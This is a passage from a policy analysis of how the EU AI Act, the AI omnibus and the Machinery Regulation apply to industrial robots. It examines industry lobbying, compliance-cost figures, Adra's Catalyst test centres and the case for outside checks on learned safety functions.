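It also went further than Adra on sandboxes. It called for a list of obligations that start-ups in a sandbox would be exempt from, and suggested suspending the Act's data requirements for short periods, with clinical trials as a model.

### What the Commission has taken up

Adra's *Apply AI Strategy Webinar* (2025) announced that, under the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the Commission would work with Adra to set up a "Catalyst" for the uptake of European robotics. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* page describes the Catalyst's three parts: centres that test robot skills, research projects to improve those skills, and funding that links research to deployment in particular sectors. The Commission planned the first pilot centre for early 2026 at the latest, at AI-MATTERS,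 the testing and experimentation facility (TEF) for manufacturing.

Adra's *From pilots to productivity* still calls the Catalyst "proposed". Adra is to coordinate it with SPRINT Robotics, and one of the Catalyst's aims is "AI Act-aligned deployment". The centres would test reusable skills for reliability, safety, performance and compatibility with other systems. Examples of these skills are picking parts from a bin and working safely next to people.

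The argument for the centres is partly about regulation. Adra's *Catalyst*, a short paper from February 2026, says AI-driven robots face a "qualification bottleneck" because there is no quick, standard way to qualify them for safety-critical work, which creates regulatory uncertainty and delays their use. Companies that buy robots would pool their resources to evaluate suppliers together, which would move some of the cost from makers to buyers. Senior industry executives would choose the problems to work on, and an independent manager could stop failing projects.

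The Catalyst takes up Adra's idea of independent testing but not its proposals for certification. Neither Adra nor the Commission describes the Catalyst's centres as having a role in legal conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Webinar recording now available* mentions assessing robots against "real operational and safety requirements" before wider use, which a buyer could do without a notified body.

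It would also be hard to turn a test of a skill into a certificate for a machine. A vision system that passed a test of safe collaboration on a light arm might not be safe on a heavier or faster arm, which needs more distance to stop.

The Commission may have moved closer to Adra's position on sandboxes. The omnibus proposals included an EU-level sandbox run by the Commission's AI Office, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But many organisations had asked for better sandboxes, including BDVA in 2021 and later euRobotics in its Vienna Statement, so it is unclear whether Adra had any influence. Robot makers may gain little from the EU-level sandbox for now, because the omnibus limits sandboxes for machinery.

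A web search found no statement by Adra on the omnibus. In March 2026, other associations sent Parliament and the Council a letter about it, published as DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). Adra's strategy would have fit either outcome for machinery, since TEFs could test a robot against the AI Act's requirements or similar ones in the Machinery Regulation.

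## Are robot makers regulated twice, and should outside bodies check their AI?

The original AI Act would have made some robot makers meet two overlapping sets of requirements, though in principle within one assessment. The AI omnibus has mostly removed this overlap. It has not changed the rule that a notified body must check learned safety functions, because that rule comes from the Machinery Regulation. Industry bodies have objected to both the overlap and the outside checks, and the two complaints are easy to confuse.

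### Who made the industry case

In December 2021, eight months after the Commission proposed the two laws, four robotics organisations called for major changes. They were the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), VDMA Robotics + Automation, EUnited Robotics and REInvest Robotics, a company led by Esben Østergaard, who founded the robot maker Universal Robots. According to Robotics and Automation News, they wanted to limit the AI Act to essential human rights risks and let makers assess their own products under both laws. They also asked for better enforcement of the machinery directive then in force. Patrick Schwarzkopf was both managing director of VDMA Robotics + Automation and a director of EUnited Robotics, so the four were not entirely independent of each other.

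That September, the IFR's president had already argued in *Concerns about the proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act* (Guerry, 2021) that lawmakers overestimated the role of "unpredictable AI" in industry. Lawmakers gave the four bodies part of what they wanted. The final Machinery Regulation lets makers self-assess most robots, but not learned safety functions that count as self-evolving.

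By 2025 the campaign's aim had changed. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) proposed merging the two sections of the AI Act's Annex I, so that AI requirements would apply to every listed product through its own sector's law. On 12 March 2026, 48 associations wrote to Parliament and the Council asking them to move product laws from Section A to Section B. EUnited, the parent body of EUnited Robotics, signed the letter. VDMA, the IFR, euRobotics and Adra are not listed as signatories.

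During the negotiations, VDMA, which represents German machinery makers, wanted at least the Machinery Regulation in Section B. The Council's presidency had proposed a compromise that would keep machinery in Section A and let the Commission limit the AI Act's application wherever machinery law had similar requirements. VDMA objected that this would require more legal acts. It warned that a halfway solution could bring more confusion than benefit, and said it would rather keep the original text. If machinery had to stay in Section A, VDMA preferred a simple priority rule, under which the AI Act would not apply to risks that a more specific product law already covered.

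VDMA got the move to Section B, but the result may be less simple than it wanted. The omnibus requires the Commission to write new health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, although VDMA had argued against adding wording on changes to such requirements.

### Where the two laws overlapped

The original AI Act did not require the maker of an industrial robot to run two separate conformity assessments, although DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), published a month after the joint letter, claims that it did and that the two could not be merged. A later answer in the same *Q&A* contradicts this claim. Article 43(3) required makers of Section A products to follow their sector's procedure and include the AI Act's requirements in it, and Article 8(2) let them combine the testing and paperwork. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), writing in Social Europe, also points out that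 the Act already had ways to prevent duplication.

DIGITALEUROPE makes a stronger argument when it says that a combined procedure still leaves two sets of requirements. Both laws deal with risk assessment and reliability, but they define some terms differently. For example, a mobile robot might use the same learned vision system to steer and to avoid people. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component broadly excludes parts that a machine needs to function, and this robot can't drive without its vision system. The original AI Act had no such exclusion, so the system might have been a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. VDMA wanted to copy the exclusion into the AI Act.

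DIGITALEUROPE also warned of a shortage of notified bodies, since only about 20 of the 44 that assess medical devices planned to seek designation under the AI Act. That is a serious problem for medical devices, but it is weaker evidence of a shortage for robots, because the notified bodies for machinery had already agreed that they could check the AI Act's requirements without full designation under it.

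The overlap was also incomplete. In its article, ETUC imagines a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, and there is no record of whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself. ETUC says the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's duties on matters such as data governance, bias and quality management.

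Machinery law covers slightly more than the forklift story suggests, because it already has a requirement on data logs. Makers' associations asked to delay that requirement in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*. But a log might show only that the network missed the person, and would not show that the training images included too few people stepping out from behind boxes. The AI Act's rules on training data address that fault directly, so the Act did add something for learned safety functions.

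### What the cost figures measure

The signatories of the March letter wrote that, according to the Commission's own analysis, a small firm with a high-risk AI system could face initial costs of up to €319,000 and then up to €150,000 a year. They said further studies put the initial cost at €600,000, which would take 30–40% of a small firm's profits. None of these figures measures the cost of being regulated twice.

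The €319,000 figure comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which outside researchers and consultants wrote for the Commission. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, warn against treating this study and the Commission's impact assessment as one source, because the Commission left out some of the study's costs. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said they had excluded the cost of quality management systems because most companies making AI already have them.

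Renda and colleagues started from cost estimates by Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, for a firm with 100 employees launching one medical device. They treated about half of the set-up and audit costs as fixed and scaled the rest by the number of staff. For a firm with 50 employees and no quality management system, they estimated a cost of €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in its first year. The table breaks down the top estimate by the study's cost items.

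| First-year cost, 50 employees, top estimate | No quality system | Existing quality system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the quality system, with training and documentation | €123,300 | €7,000 |
| Setting up an information security system | €22,500 | €22,500 |
| Outside audits of the two systems | €82,200 | €82,200 |
| Product documentation | €22,500 | €22,500 |
| Notified body's review of the product documentation | €5,600 | €5,600 |
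| An employee to maintain the system | €62,400 | €62,400 |
| Total | €318,500 | €202,200 |

More than a third of the €319,000 is the cost of building a quality system from scratch. For a firm that already has one, Renda and colleagues estimate €159,000 to €202,000. This is probably too high, because it includes €62,400 for an employee to maintain the system, which they write such a firm would pay anyway. Without it, the range falls to about €97,000 to €140,000.

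The higher figure may still be relevant to some small robot makers. Machinery law lets a maker have a notified body examine its design instead of auditing a full quality system. The AI Act, however, required every provider of high-risk AI to have a quality system. For a firm without one, this would have been a new expense, but it would have come from a new duty rather than from doing the same work twice. The expense may return by 2028, because the Commission's new machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's article on quality management.

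The study's estimate covers only the AI Act's assessment and does not subtract work a maker already does for machinery law. This weakens the industry's case, because the more the two laws overlap, the more of that work a maker can reuse. *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, gives a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for firms that can reuse existing systems such as risk management. The top of this range is about an eighth of the figure in the March letter, which ZVEI had signed.

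ZVEI thinks the real costs are higher. It also reasonably points out that industrial AI sells in small numbers. An extra €40,000 adds €800 to the cost of each robot if the maker sells 50, but only €8 if it sells 5,000.

The figure of €150,000 a year is harder to trace. Renda and colleagues put running costs at €71,400, less than half that, and the signatories cite no other source for their figure.

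The signatories cite *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) for the €600,000 figure. The paper draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, but its section on compliance costs does not contain that total. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, by DIGITALEUROPE's director general (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), lists three amounts that add up to it: €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff.

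These amounts come from interviews with different kinds of firm. Legal technology companies gave a range for their annual costs, with €300,000 at the top. One medical technology company estimated €200,000, and AI providers expected to pay €100,000 a year for compliance staff. The legal technology companies' costs may already include staff, in which case the total counts staff costs twice. Kilian and colleagues attribute none of the three amounts to a machine maker.

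DIGITALEUROPE has also changed its description of the €600,000. In April 2026 it said the figure was based on Commission methodology. After the political deal in May, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) called it a "duplicative" cost that a typical small manufacturer would now avoid. But the interviewees were estimating the cost of complying with the AI Act and its standards, and much of that cost would not be duplicative.

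The letter does not explain its figure of a 30–40% fall in profits. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, published a similar calculation, in which a €400,000 quality system cuts a year's profit by 40% at a firm with €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin. At €600,000, the same firm would lose 60%, so the letter's percentage and its cost figure don't seem to match.

DIGITALEUROPE also put the cost of the "dual-track system" at €31 billion over five years. Mueller produced that figure in 2021 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, but as an estimate of what the whole AI Act would cost the EU economy. CEPS, which led the Commission's cost study, called a figure of more than €30 billion grossly exaggerated. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) argues that Mueller probably applied a 17% compliance cost to all AI investment, although only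 about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk.

Measuring double regulation would mean working out what the AI Act adds for a firm that already complies with machinery law. The Commission estimate that ZVEI reports comes closest, but it isn't specific to robots.

### Is machinery law enough by itself?

In 2021 Østergaard argued that the machinery directive's approach was sufficient and that the problem was enforcement. He said many devices on sale in Europe broke existing safety law (Robotics 24/7, *Robotics Leaders Ask Policymakers to Reconsider EU AI Act*). If he is right, this weakens the case for self-assessment, because many of those devices' makers had presumably declared their own products safe.

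Østergaard also said that safety-rated systems need predictability or a known time between failures, and that deep learning can provide neither. That is a good reason to leave safety to a laser scanner. It also suggests that rules written for conventional parts may not be enough when a maker relies on a neural network to protect people.

Bonefeld-Dahl made a different argument in 2026, that there had been no red flags in these sectors so far. This is weak evidence that the law is adequate for robots. A year earlier, the European standards organisations' representative had said that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems, so few accidents from them would be expected even if the law were inadequate.

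By then the campaign's argument did not depend on existing machinery law being enough. In its April Q&A, DIGITALEUROPE promised that all the high-risk obligations would remain and only the legal route for applying them would change. It had been less definite in June 2025, when it wanted the Commission to add AI requirements to sector laws "when necessary" and never go beyond the AI Act. Unions therefore had some reason to ask for firm guarantees.

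ETUC calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo", but it seems unfair to blame the move for the wait. The omnibus also delayed the direct duties to 2 August 2028 for products that stayed in Section A, so machinery would probably have waited just as long there. The move creates an extra gap only if the Commission misses its deadline. ETUC's stronger point is that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry the safeguards over.

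industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, objects to removing machinery from what it calls the automatic classification of high-risk AI. It fears that some high-impact applications will escape stricter oversight. Strictly speaking, the classification remains, and what the omnibus removed is the direct application of most duties.

But industriAll Europe also worries about surveillance, heavier workloads and workers losing their say. Its objection is stronger on these points, because employers no longer seem to have a duty to tell workers about high-risk systems.

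### Outside checks on learned safety functions

In September 2025, four makers' associations asked the Commission to delay the compulsory outside check for items 5 and 6 until at least 24 months after its guide had settled what "self-evolving" covers. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* names the associations as CECE (construction equipment), CECIMO (machine tools), EGMF (garden equipment) and FEM (materials handling). They argued that safety functions lie deep in a machine's architecture, so a maker needs to know which assessment applies before it designs the machine.

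ETUC replied that nobody could say when the guide would be ready, and its AI text was indeed still awaiting full approval in November 2026. Under the associations' proposal, the outside check therefore could not have begun before late 2028. ETUC's claim that the regulation was already clear is less convincing, because Commission officials and CEMA have long argued over the term "self-evolving".

ETUC also denied that missing standards were an obstacle. Authorities can accredit a notified body by reviewing its procedures against the state of the art, checking that its staff are competent and having it demonstrate its methods on test models. Notified bodies could therefore work without standards, but there may be too few of them. Renda and colleagues found in 2021 that suitable bodies were in extremely short supply. They did not estimate the sales a firm loses while it waits for a certificate,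 which could cost a small robot maker more than the assessment.

The four associations dropped the AI request when they updated their paper in March 2026, without giving a reason. IBF Solutions suggests they may have wanted to improve their chances on cybersecurity.

In 2026, VDMA asked that the AI Act not require third-party assessment where the product's own law does not. This was a narrower request than the 2021 call for self-assessment under both laws. It would not help makers of systems under items 5 and 6, because the machinery law already requires third-party assessment for those systems.

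One of Bonefeld-Dahl's examples shows why an outside check may be worthwhile. Animals kept triggering a manufacturer's safety light barriers at night and shutting down production. The firm developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. Bonefeld-Dahl presents this as a loss caused by regulation, and the camera may well have been useful. But it would have controlled whether the machine stopped, so if it mistook a crouching worker for an animal, the machine could keep running. Even if machinery were moved to Section B, the firm would probably still have needed a notified body, because the camera uses machine learning to perform a safety function.

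The firm could test the camera itself, but it might leave crouching workers out of its test images for the same reason it left them out of the training images. A notified body with its own recordings would be more likely to notice the problem. DIGITALEUROPE rightly objects that certifiers profit from compulsory checks and that more work for them does not by itself make products safer, but makers also profit from assessing themselves.

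The case for an outside check looks stronger for now, mainly because there are no harmonised standards for learned safety functions. Good standards with demanding tests would weaken that case. The EU could then move these systems to Part B of the machinery list, which allows self-assessment where standards cover all the requirements.

### How euRobotics and Adra compare

euRobotics shares some of the industry's complaints. Its 2024 remark that companies avoid developing robots in Europe is close to what Bonefeld-Dahl says about abandoned projects. Its description of robots caught between general and sector rules is the nearest it comes to the argument about double regulation, but euRobotics did not ask lawmakers to move machinery to Section B, or to put one law ahead of the other.

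The difference is larger on outside checks. In 2021 the four bodies asked for self-assessment, and in 2025 the four associations asked for a delay. euRobotics is not known to have published a request for either, and it has called for "risk-proportionate" regulation without specifying who should check a robot's AI.

Unlike the joint letter's proposals, the test sites and better-matched standards that Adra proposes would not require moving any law between sections. They would also help a firm that still needed a notified body after such a move.

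Some euRobotics members may also belong to associations that signed the letter, and may prefer to lobby through them. Others are universities and research institutes that don't sell machines. euRobotics has not said what it thinks of Section B or of notified bodies, and neither its membership nor its silence is evidence that it supports or opposes them.
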